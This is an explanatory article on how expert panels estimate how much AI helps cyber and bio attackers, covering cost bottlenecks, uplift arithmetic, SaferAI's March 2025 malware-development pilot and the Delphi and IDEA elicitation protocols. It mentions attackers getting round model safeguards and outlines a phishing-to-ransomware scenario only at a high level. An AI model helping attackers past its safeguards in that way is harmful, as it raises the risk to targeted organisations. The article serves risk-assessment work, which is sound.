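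Experts can easily mistake a long task for a hard one. *Cybench*, a set of hacking exercises for testing AI systems, measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* adopted that measure but warned that some exercises take a long time because they are tedious or repetitive. The distinction matters because AI may get through tedious work quickly and still fail at a short task that needs an unusual idea.

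Conversely, a step may have been hard even if successful attackers passed it quickly. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, an essay on why the universe appears so empty, illustrates this with five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. Without a deadline, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where the person opens all five in time, the third lock takes about 12 minutes on average and the fourth and fifth take about 14 minutes each. The fifth is ten times harder than the fourth, but their times are about the same because anyone who spent much longer on either lock ran out of time.

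Attackers have limited time because money runs out and defenders fix weaknesses, so the attempts that succeed are mostly the quick ones. An investigator who has studied only successful intrusions may therefore give time estimates that are too short for the steps that defeat most people. Organisers should ask how long a typical group would spend on a step before succeeding or giving up, and separately how long successful groups take.

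### Cost

Rodriguez and colleagues defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. They chose thirteen high-impact cyberattacks from 2010 onwards and recruited ten offensive security specialists at Google. Each specialist estimated the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat every phase of two attacks, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. Seven attacks had two estimators, who could each revise their figures after seeing the other's. For the other six, a second specialist commented on the estimator's figures.

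The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) came out as a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and averaged 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%.

By this measure, a phase can be a bottleneck without being unusually expensive. If seven phases cost the same, each would take about 14% of the total, and all would qualify. The salary also affects the result, because attackers with cheaper labour would spend a larger share of their money on the phases that require purchases. With so few attacks, a single one can also change an average greatly. The final phase, in which intruders carry out their objective, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 after the team left out SolarWinds, an espionage operation discovered in 2020.

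Cost is a sensible quantity to measure when an attacker with enough money and time can eventually succeed. If a step costs c per try and works with probability p, and the attacker can repeat it, the average cost of getting through is c/p. A step that works 10% of the time at $1,000 a try costs $10,000 on average, while one that works half the time at $40,000 a try costs $80,000. The less reliable step is therefore much cheaper to pass. Experts who leave out the cost of failed tries will underestimate the cost of both steps.

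SaferAI chose probability over cost for its models. Murray and colleagues argue that probability applies to more kinds of risk, whereas measuring cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. They consider the two approaches complementary and concede that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift. In their models, cost mainly affects how many attacks people launch.

### Attempts that never begin

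As with failed reconnaissance, some obstacles reduce the number of attempts instead of the chance that each succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

number of groups × attempts per group × P.

If 50 groups each made two attempts a year and P were 0.008, they would succeed 0.8 times a year on average. Suppose AI makes preparation easier, so that 75 groups each make four attempts a year. This triples the number of attempts, from 100 to 300. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls an increase in attempts *volume uplift* and an increase in the success rate *efficacy uplift*. If AI also multiplies P by 3.6, as in the earlier example, expected successes rise by a factor of 10.8, to about 8.6 a year, but a panel asked only about success rates would report only the 3.6-fold increase.

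The number of attempts and the chance of success can influence each other. Murray and colleagues expect a higher chance of success to attract more attackers, but they left this link out to keep their calculations manageable. An obstacle that already lowers the number of attempts should not also appear as a step, because the model would then count it twice.

### Dividing the credit between steps

Once a panel has estimated the effect of AI on each step, people will want to know how much each step contributed to the total increase. In the example, 10,000 attempts yield 80 successes at baseline and 288 with AI, an increase of 208. Help with step 3 alone would add 160, and help with step 4 alone would add 16. The remaining 32 successes happen only when attackers have both kinds of help.

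Each step's credit therefore depends on which step is counted first. If step 3 improves first, it adds 160 and step 4 then adds 48. If step 4 improves first, it adds 16 and step 3 then adds 192. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages what each step adds over all possible orders. Step 3 gets (160 + 192) ÷ 2 = 176 and step 4 gets (16 + 48) ÷ 2 = 32, so step 3's share of the total of 208 is about 85%.

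*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the Shapley method to the logarithm of the risk instead. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each step adds the same amount whatever the order, and its Shapley value is simply the logarithm of its gain:

log 3.6 = log 3 + log 1.2

In natural logarithms, this is 1.281 = 1.099 + 0.182, so step 3 gets 1.099 ÷ 1.281, or about 86%, of the credit, and step 4 gets about 14%. These shares are easy to calculate even for a chain with many steps.

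The shares are also easy to misuse. Blocking the AI's help with step 3 would leave 96 of the 288 successes, which removes 192 of the 208 extra attacks, or 92%, rather than the 86% that the step's share might suggest. Blocking the help with step 4 would remove 48, or 23%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because some attacks need help with both steps. Anyone choosing a safeguard should work out what would happen with it in place instead of relying on the shares.

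A share also doesn't show how large the increase is. If AI raises one step's chance by 1% and changes nothing else, that step's share is 100%, even though the effect is trivial. SaferAI's percentages count declines as negative contributions and divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of them all. If AI doubled the chance at one step and halved it at another, the steps would score +50% and −50%, even though P would not have changed.

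### Scores and words that do not multiply

Multiplying difficulty ratings from 1 to 5 as if they were probabilities can rank attacks in the wrong order. Suppose attack A has two steps, rated 1 and 5, and attack B has two steps, rated 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so B looks slightly harder. But if the experts' ratings from 1 to 5 correspond to success rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 20% and 2%, A succeeds 1.8% of the time and B 35% of the time, which makes B nearly twenty times as likely to work.

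But such ratings form an *ordinal scale*, on which only the order has meaning. The organiser could have labelled the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing what any expert meant, and A would then have scored 16 and B 8. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that multiplication needs a *ratio scale*, such as weight or probability, on which twice the number means twice the amount. Adding scores can be legitimate if each extra point stands for the same proportional change, such as halving the chance of success. The scores are then logarithms, but the organiser has to define them that way before the experts use them.

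Engineers make this mistake in established procedures. Krisper criticises failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for ranking faults, because it multiplies a severity score from 1 to 10 by other scores. He also repeats the risk analyst Anthony Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. A US military risk matrix would probably rate the first as medium and the second as high, although the first releases 52.5 pounds a week.

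Words like "likely" have the same weakness, even when an institution defines them. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares official scales on which "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO. On the food authority's scale, an attack with four "likely" steps could have an overall chance of success between 19% and 66%.

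Without a definition, the spread is much wider. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when speaking of avalanches, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. They may have judged the word against how rarely slopes avalanche, and a security specialist could do the same with a rare kind of attack. Giving people the climate panel's table of definitions reduced the inconsistency only slightly, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. If someone will multiply a panel's answers, the panel should give numbers from the start and explain its reasons in words.

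### Matching the quantity to the decision

Asking for every quantity at every step would exhaust the panel, so the organiser should begin with the decision that the answers will inform.

| Decision | Quantity to estimate | Result in the four-step example |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps should the panel examine closely? | Quick difficulty rating or ranking | Steps 3 and 4 |
| Which AI ability should a developer test or restrict first? | Gain from AI at each step, q/p | Step 3, threefold |
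| Where could a future breakthrough matter most? | Largest possible gain, 1/p | Step 4, tenfold |
| Which step should defenders strengthen? | Cost of halving the attacker's chance at each step | Halving any step halves P |
| How much time would defenders have to notice an attack? | Elapsed time for each step | Step 2, 30 of 40 weeks |
| Could a group with a given budget succeed? | Average cost of passing each step, including failed tries | Depends on the cost per try |
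| Would AI bring in new kinds of attacker? | Number of willing groups able to complete every step, with and without AI | Needs separate estimates for weak and strong groups |
| How many successful attacks should a government expect? | Groups × attempts per group × P | 0.8 a year, rising to 8.6 |
| Which steps account for an estimated increase in P? | Logarithm of each step's gain, as a share of the total | Step 3, about 86% |

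## Asking how much AI would change a step

The gain from AI at a step, q/p, is calculated from two estimates for the same attacker, one without the AI (p) and one with it (q). The second estimate depends on what each expert imagines, because it describes a situation that may not exist yet. Most of the work in writing the question is getting all the experts to imagine the same situation.

### Two estimates for one attacker

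The two estimates should differ only in whether the attacker has AI. An expert who pictures an amateur working without AI and an experienced criminal working with it will count the effect of experience as uplift from AI.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the success rates of two groups of novices in a trial. Both groups had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks, one with only the internet and the other with language models as well. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone and 40% with the models. The median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%. The virologists expected a slightly larger gain in percentage points (10 against 8), but the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected it to raise the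 rate by only a third. A panel should report both estimates, not only the difference, because the attacker's overall chance is multiplied by the ratio between them.

These forecasters were thinking about a real trial, whose organisers had already decided who took part and what they could use. A question about attackers has to state such things itself:

- the attacker's skill, including skill at using AI;
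- what the attacker has without the AI in question, which could be no aid at all, the internet or older AI models;
- the time allowed and the number of tries;
- the defences;
- whether the attacker has full access to the model or has to get past its safeguards;
- what the model can do, and whether it does so reliably or only occasionally;
- what counts as success.

For example, a question might describe five criminals with several years' experience who have three months to get a malicious program running on the network of a large company with a round-the-clock security team. They have the internet and commercial hacking tools but no language model. Experts would estimate the chance that they succeed. The second version would be the same, except that the criminals would also have a language model without safeguards that solves a named set of exercises at least nine times in ten.

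How much reliability matters depends on the step. If attackers can check the model's work in private and discard the failures, a model that succeeds once in ten tries may be nearly as useful as one that always succeeds. But if every failure sets off an alarm, the unreliable model may be less useful than no model at all.

The comparison needs particular care now that attackers already have AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, limited to technology like that of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. AI developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies have started to compare their models with their competitors'.

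With a post-AI baseline, a large total increase can look like a series of small ones. Suppose each of five successive models multiplies an attacker's chance of completing a step by 1.1. Each release adds only a few percentage points, but together they raise the chance from 25% to about 40%. A company deciding whether to release the fifth model may reasonably want to know what that model adds, while a government planning its defences needs the total. A panel can serve both by estimating the chance under three conditions: without AI, with the AI already available, and with the new model.

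### Access to the model

A capable model helps only the attackers who have access to it. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a SaferAI pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told their panel to assume that attackers had access, either by getting round the model's safeguards or by holding a copy of the model. The panel estimated the chance of success given access and left the chance of access as a separate question.

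To find the overall chance, an assessor also has to include the attackers who never get access. Suppose a group succeeds 25% of the time without the model and 45% of the time with it, and has a 30% chance of getting access. Its overall chance is

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 25% = 31%.

The uplift is therefore 6 percentage points, compared with 20 if access were certain. Multiplying the chance of access by the chance of success with access would give 13.5%, which is below the baseline because it leaves out groups that succeed without the model.

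Keeping the two estimates apart also lets an assessor update one without asking the panel again. If better safeguards cut the chance of access to 10%, the overall chance falls to 27%. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, the chance of access is close to 100%. But groups that get past safeguards may be more skilled than those that don't, and might have succeeded more often anyway, so both estimates should refer to a stated level of skill.

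### What AI would change, and what the world would be like

An organiser can ask a causal question about what a capability would change if everything else stayed the same. Or they can ask for a conditional forecast of what the world will be like if the capability exists by a certain date. The correct answers can be very different, even though the questions sound similar.

Suppose AI progress over the next two years is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress would make a certain hacking capability likely to appear, but would also give attackers many other useful tools.

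| AI progress | Chance that the capability appears | Attacker's success without it | Attacker's success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 12% |

The capability multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 1.2 whether progress is fast or slow. Across the two cases, it raises the average chance from 25% to 30%, which answers the causal question. A forecaster who assumes that the capability exists will also infer that progress has probably been fast, and will predict a success rate of 0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 41%. One who assumes that it doesn't exist will infer that progress has probably been slow, and will predict 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%, or 16%. The first forecast is more than two and a half times the second, but the capability causes only a small part of the difference.

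A conditional forecast can also understate how much a capability helps attackers. If the capability tends to appear alongside much better AI defences, the forecast might show attackers doing worse even though the capability helps each of them.

*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes an online forecasting market that put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other prices in the market implied about 5% if it did not. The gap might mean that declaring the zone would cause a nuclear war, or only that it would show NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. Deciding by coin toss would separate the two explanations, though nobody would want NATO to do that. For AI, a randomised trial does the same job and is acceptable to run. An organiser without a trial can ask experts to imagine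 two identical groups in the same year, with a coin toss deciding which one gets the model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports conditional forecasts from a survey of experts. The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test by early 2026. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, so they would have taken an early 2026 result as evidence that AI in general was advancing much faster than they had thought. Some of the fivefold rise may therefore reflect their surprise at AI's general progress rather than the value of troubleshooting skill to an attacker.

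Conditional forecasts are useful for finding warning signs. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates. The top-scoring event in a comparison with popular questions from forecasting websites was AI causing deaths on a large scale, followed by an ineffective response. Such a disaster would be informative partly because it would show how governments respond, regardless of its direct effect on the risk.

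A developer deciding whether to restrict a capability needs to know what effect it would have. Righetti, for example, worked out how the risk of bioterrorism would change if AI raised the share of science graduates able to do a demanding laboratory task by ten percentage points.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the conditions occurs. If the capability appears by the date, nobody will learn whether the experts were right about a world without it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds that a forecast can influence which condition occurs. An alarming estimate might persuade a developer to withhold the capability, which would leave the estimate untested.

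### The March 2025 pilot

SaferAI's pilot, published in March 2025, was an early attempt to use an AI system's test results to estimate an attacker's chance of success. In its scenario, a cybercrime group sends carefully targeted fraudulent emails to a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. The group installs malicious software, spreads through the company's network, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The panel estimated the chance of success at one step, developing and deploying the software, assuming the emails had already worked. The organisers chose this step because it depends on coding, which several benchmarks measured.

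They took five hacking exercises from Cybench, which ranks exercises by the fastest human team's time. The exercises had to resemble an attacker's work, relate to creating malware and cover a wide range of difficulty. The fastest times ranged from 7 minutes for the easiest, analysing a malicious script, to five and a half hours for the hardest, breaking into a web application behind a protective filter.

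For each exercise, the experts estimated the attacker's chance of success with an AI model, assuming the exercise was the hardest the model could solve. The organisers told them the chance without AI was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had produced for another study.

The two-hour session took place online. Each exercise lasted 15 minutes and followed a compressed version of the IDEA protocol. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading a description and writing down a private estimate, five minutes reading and discussing one another's answers, and two and a half minutes revising their estimates. They worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation separated.

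The organisers invited twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI, and eleven accepted. Two of them could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The organisers later found that two experts had misread the question, so they excluded those experts' answers. The published table contains five complete sets of estimates, three from group A and two from group B. One of the study's five authors was also a participant.

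Murray and colleagues reported that AI models of the time raised the attacker's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that models able to solve nearly everything in Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The organisers derived the first range from a curve fitted to the experts' answers, rather than asking the panel for it directly. The best models could then reliably solve exercises that had taken the fastest humans up to about half an hour, which placed them between the pilot's first and second exercises.

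### Two readings of the same exercises

The estimates behind the averages were sharply split. The mean final estimates below are from the five experts who appear in the published table for every exercise.

| Fastest human time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
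| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

On the hardest exercise, the three experts in group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both experts in group B answered 38%. The average was 58% and the reported range was 40–65%, but none of the five gave a figure within that range.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical ability, so a model that could solve difficult problems would help them a lot. They also thought the harder exercises were close to real malware development. Group B said that each exercise was an isolated puzzle, whereas real malware work involves many connected problems. They added that few criminals know how to use a language model well.

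It is unclear how much the discussions caused this split. On the second exercise, the three experts in group A already gave private estimates of 35% to 55%, compared with 27% and 30% in group B, so the groups may have contained different kinds of people. But one expert in group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard an exercise was and more about whether it resembled a real network. In group A, an expert who had privately put the fourth exercise at 40% moved to 55% after seeing the others' estimates of 55% and 60%. Because the experts influenced one another, their five answers provide less information than five independent ones would.

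The question stated what the AI could do, so the gap of 34 percentage points between the two groups on the hardest exercise came mainly from their different views of how useful that ability would be to a criminal. Murray and colleagues call this the inference gap, the distance between what a test of an AI system measures and what an attacker needs in practice. They concluded that more exercises of the same kind would not help, since group B would be just as doubtful about another puzzle.

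An organiser can reveal the gap by splitting the question. Suppose both groups thought that the attacker would succeed 80% of the time if the model's skill carried over to real malware work, and 25% of the time if it did not. Group A's 72% would then imply about an 85% chance that the skill carries over, and group B's 38% about a 24% chance. Researchers could test whether it carries over by giving the model realistic work on a simulated company network. If the experts disagreed about the 80% instead, they would know to discuss the attackers and the defences.

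Some of the written reasons suggest that the experts were judging by impressions. One found the fourth exercise very impressive but admitted not following every stage of it. Another thought they might have overrated the fifth because they were weak in the programming language it used. The experts had seven and a half minutes for each exercise, including time to write down an estimate, so they could hardly have studied it closely.

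### The pull of the baseline and the order

People tend to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. Everyone in the pilot saw the figure of 25% before answering. For the easiest exercise, all five final estimates were between 25.5% and 28%. Anchoring could explain this, but so could good judgment. One expert reasoned that a group with a 25% chance of success probably already had the skills for that exercise. We can't tell which explanation is right because no expert answered without seeing the figure.

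Supplying a baseline also makes an answer ambiguous if the expert disagrees with it. If the organisers' baseline is 25%, an expert who thinks the true figure is 10% and that AI would double it could answer 20%, their honest estimate, or 50%, which doubles the organisers' figure. An answer of 20% would make AI appear to lower the attacker's chances.

With a blind baseline, each expert estimates the chance without AI before seeing anyone else's figure. The organiser can then calculate q/p for each person and separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about how hard the step is. This takes extra time, and it initially withholds the reference figure, which contains information experts should use if it is based on good records. The organiser can show the figure and the reasons for it after the private estimates, then let the experts revise. In a larger panel, half could start blind and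 half from the reference figure, which would show how much the figure shifts their answers.

The pilot presented its exercises in order of difficulty, and some participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Some rise was correct, because if an exercise is the hardest a model can solve, the model can generally solve the easier ones too, so an expert's estimate should not fall as the exercises get harder. But the order may have made the rises too large, and the pilot offers no way to correct for this because every group saw the exercises in the same order.

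Two members of group A lowered their estimates between the second exercise and the third. One went from 45% to 40% because the third seemed more tedious than creative, and wrote that the model that could solve the second might be more useful to the attacker. This expert judged the third exercise in isolation, although a model that could solve it should also have been able to solve the second. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the human panel's risk estimates rose steadily with task difficulty.

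Randomizing the order of the exercises would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of position. Each group discusses an exercise together, so the order would have to vary between groups, and a panel with only two groups could not separate the effects well. After the last exercise, experts should see all their answers arranged by difficulty so that they can correct any they did not intend.

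Practice questions would catch misreadings before they affect the results. In the pilot, one member of group B put the easiest exercise at 75% and revised this to 30% after the discussion, which suggests a misunderstanding. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* used a seven-person IDEA panel to study the risks of moving birds for conservation. The panel had no formal training session, which the paper describes as a departure from best practice that may have added noise to the first round of estimates. A practice question with an obvious answer, such as the effect of a model that can solve nothing useful, would quickly reveal anyone who had misread the task.

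### Better wording and later studies

The pilot's participants asked what defences the company had, how good the criminals were at using language models and how long they had to succeed. The wording also left unclear whether the model solved an exercise every time or only once. SaferAI's full method, published nine months later, defines the hardest task a model can solve as one it solves more than nine times in ten, while mostly failing at anything harder. Murray and colleagues also encourage experts to infer what such a model could do beyond the skills in that one exercise. This guards against the mistake over the third exercise, but the estimate still includes the inference gap, since experts may infer very different abilities from the same exercise.

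Tasks closer to real work should narrow the gap. The pilot's recommendations included uplift trials and combinations of tests with different weaknesses. Even a good trial leaves a lot to infer. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without them. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory only about doubled their estimate because the risk also depends on whether anyone attempts an attack and on all the steps the trial did not cover.

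A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about SaferAI's approach, proposed describing everything a model can do and asking experts to estimate the annual damage directly. He argued that adding up separate estimates misses how people react, because profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses make defenders spend more. Experts can account for these reactions when they estimate the total directly. But two experts could give the same figure for opposite reasons, and the organiser would not discover a disagreement like the one between groups A and B.

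Every expert in the pilot started from a 25% baseline, which came from *Estimating the marginal risk of LLMs*, a study by Murray, Dreksler and colleagues that the pilot listed as forthcoming. The study does not seem to have appeared under this title by October 2026, so outsiders cannot check how the forecasters arrived at that number.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the experts with language models, partly because a three-round Delphi with people typically takes three to four months. It compares the models' answers with those of human panels, including the March 2025 pilot. The pilot is a weak standard of comparison because its five participants split into two camps on the hardest exercise, so a simulated panel that matched their average would match none of their individual answers. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were concerned that this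 use of language models lacks empirical validation. The report also cites research which found that the models were inconsistent with one another and biased towards well-represented contexts. That bias is a particular problem for attack steps that depend on tacit knowledge.

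## How Delphi, nominal group and IDEA sessions work

In the early 1950s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, asked seven experts to think like Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. The group consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

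The original report stayed secret for about ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then presented the procedure as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Nobody could check the bomb estimate, so although the narrower range shows that the experts came to agree, it doesn't show that they became more accurate.

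### Delphi

A Delphi panel does not have to meet. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define the method by four features. The panellists stay anonymous, they answer in repeated rounds, the organisers report the group's answers to them between rounds, and the mean or median of the last round becomes the group's answer.

In the classical version, panellists first answer an open questionnaire by writing down what could stop an attacker, and the organisers merge the answers into one list. In the second questionnaire, panellists give numerical estimates. Eight panellists might put the chance of passing one step at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 60%. The organisers then send everyone the median, 17.5%, and the range of the middle half of the answers, roughly 10% to 33%.

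On the third questionnaire, panellists can revise their figures, and anyone still outside the middle half of the panel's answers gives a written reason. The organisers circulate these reasons before asking for a final estimate. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a series of four questionnaires in which people with outlying answers either defend or reconsider them. Because answers are anonymous, the panellist who answered 60% can change their mind without embarrassment.

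Many organisers shorten the process by writing the questions themselves and feeding back only averages. Rowe and Wright tested whether reasons matter by comparing three groups. One re-estimated without feedback, another saw averages, and the third saw other people's reasons but no averages. People who saw reasons were less likely to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend collecting reasons from everyone, since two people can give the same number for different reasons.

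The organisers stop when the answers settle, usually after two or three rounds of numerical estimates. In one experiment that Rowe and Wright cite, accuracy improved until the third round and then fell, while in another it improved until the fourth. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) found that the spread of opinions usually kept narrowing from one round to the next. Some panellists also drop out with each added round, and those who leave may simply be the busiest.

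Rowe and Wright suggest 5 to 20 panellists. One experiment compared panels of 5, 7, 9 and 11 people and found no clear difference in accuracy, so an organiser with a few good specialists gains little by recruiting dozens more. Rowe and Wright also advise choosing people from different specialities. For a biological pathway, that could mean including someone who has trained novices in a laboratory and someone who studies violent groups.

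### The nominal group technique

A nominal group meets in one room, but its members do much of the work alone. The facilitator asks a question such as "What could stop an intruder from getting into this company's network?" and everyone writes a list in silence. The facilitator then goes round the table, taking one idea from each person in turn, until nobody has anything to add. The participants clarify the items and merge duplicates. They then vote privately, for example by giving five points to the obstacle they consider hardest, four to the next, and so on.

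The nominal group technique is a good way to find the steps before anyone draws a diagram. The experiments with fault trees showed that people who see a tidy diagram tend not to notice what it leaves out. In a nominal group, participants write down their ideas silently before they have seen any list, then take turns sharing them so that a talkative participant doesn't fill the list with their own.

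The points are much less useful for estimating probabilities. If all seven participants rank obstacle X first and obstacle Y second, X gets 35 points and Y gets 28. If X stops 90% of attackers, the totals would be the same whether Y stops 89% or 10%. The group can use its ranking to choose which obstacles to study, but someone still has to ask for the probabilities.

A nominal group can produce numerical estimates if its members estimate privately, talk, and then estimate privately again. Rowe and Wright use "nominal group" to mean this version, and found six studies comparing it with Delphi. The nominal group did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and the other three showed no notable difference. They saw no strong reason to hold a meeting, since Delphi does not require everyone to be in the same place at the same time.

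### IDEA

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion to Delphi's private estimates. It arose from Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps in enough detail for an organiser to follow.

Preparation takes two weeks to four months. At least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft questions for ambiguity. The organisers then hold an opening meeting, often by teleconference, to explain the procedure and go through the questions. From then until the discussion, panellists must not talk to one another about the exercise, though they can consult anyone else and use any source.

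In the *investigate* step, each expert answers the questions alone and gives a private estimate. Hemming and colleagues allow about two weeks for this when the panel works remotely. They recommend holding back background data until the discussion, because experts may anchor on it. In SaferAI's March 2025 pilot, everyone instead saw the 25% baseline at the start.

An analyst then looks for slips, such as a lowest value that exceeds the highest or a proportion where the form asked for a percentage, and checks them with the expert. Everyone receives a graph of all the estimates, labelled with code names. The experts *discuss* the estimates, and the facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts then *estimate* again in private. The organisers exclude anyone who dropped out after the first round and *aggregate* the remaining answers,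 usually by taking a simple average. The panel reviews the result, and the organisers report the individual estimates alongside it.

Experts use the discussion to expose misreadings, test arguments and share evidence. They may understand each other and still disagree because the evidence supports more than one answer. Pressing them to agree would hide that uncertainty from the decision-maker.

In one example from the guide, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their figures and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The discussion clearly helped, but the first-round median was already no higher than 0.5, so the organisers could have avoided most of the error without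 any discussion by using the median instead of the average.

Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 participants, although they cite evidence that adding people beyond 6 to 12 improves a group only slightly. Discussion may work better in smaller groups. Murray and colleagues divided the pilot's panel partly because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

The guide also advises against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At that rate, the 50 estimates that SaferAI wanted for its ransomware model would take about three days, not counting the second round.

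### The four-part question

IDEA asks for a range as well as a best guess. For an attack step, the organiser could describe a group of attackers, ask the expert to imagine 100 such groups attempting the step, and then ask:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest number of groups that would succeed?
2. Realistically, what is the highest number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

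The questions come in this order because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. Asking for the extremes first makes them think about what could produce a very low or very high number. The word "realistically" discourages useless answers such as 0 and 100. The confidence level starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely outside the range than inside it.

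Hemming and colleagues use all four parts mainly for quantities. When they ask for the probability of a single event, they drop the fourth part, which would require experts to rate their confidence in their own probability estimate. Asking about 100 groups avoids much of this difficulty, because the expert then estimates a quantity, the number of groups.

Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst stretches or shrinks their ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

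new lowest = best − (best − lowest) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

new highest = best + (highest − best) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, with a range of 10% to 40% at 60% confidence. To widen the range to 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33. The lower distance grows from 10 percentage points to 13.3 and the upper from 20 to 26.7, so the new range is about 7% to 47%. The best guess stays at 20%.

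Speirs-Bridge and others found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level, and the analyst rescaled the range afterwards, than when everyone was asked for a range at a set level, such as 80%. Hemming and colleagues report this finding in their guide but do not give the size of the improvement.

The formula assumes that the width of a range grows in proportion to confidence. Usually it should grow faster, because each increase in confidence requires covering less likely values. If the expert's belief followed a bell-shaped curve on each side of the best guess, the 80% range would be about 5% to 50%. The formula is also misleading near certainty, because it would put the same expert's 100% range at 3% to 53%, as if values outside that range were impossible.

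Unlikely steps cause another problem. If an expert gives a best guess of 5% and a range of 1% to 30% at 50% confidence, the new lowest value is −1.4%. The analyst has to set it to zero, although the expert never suggested that the step was impossible. Using that zero in a chain of steps would make the estimated chance of success for the whole attack zero.

Hemming and colleagues accept the formula because its main purpose is to put the ranges on one graph for discussion. In their experience, fitting a curve instead makes little difference to how the graph looks, and experts who dislike their rescaled range can change it in the second round. These reasons do not apply when an organiser uses the ends of the rescaled ranges directly in a risk calculation.

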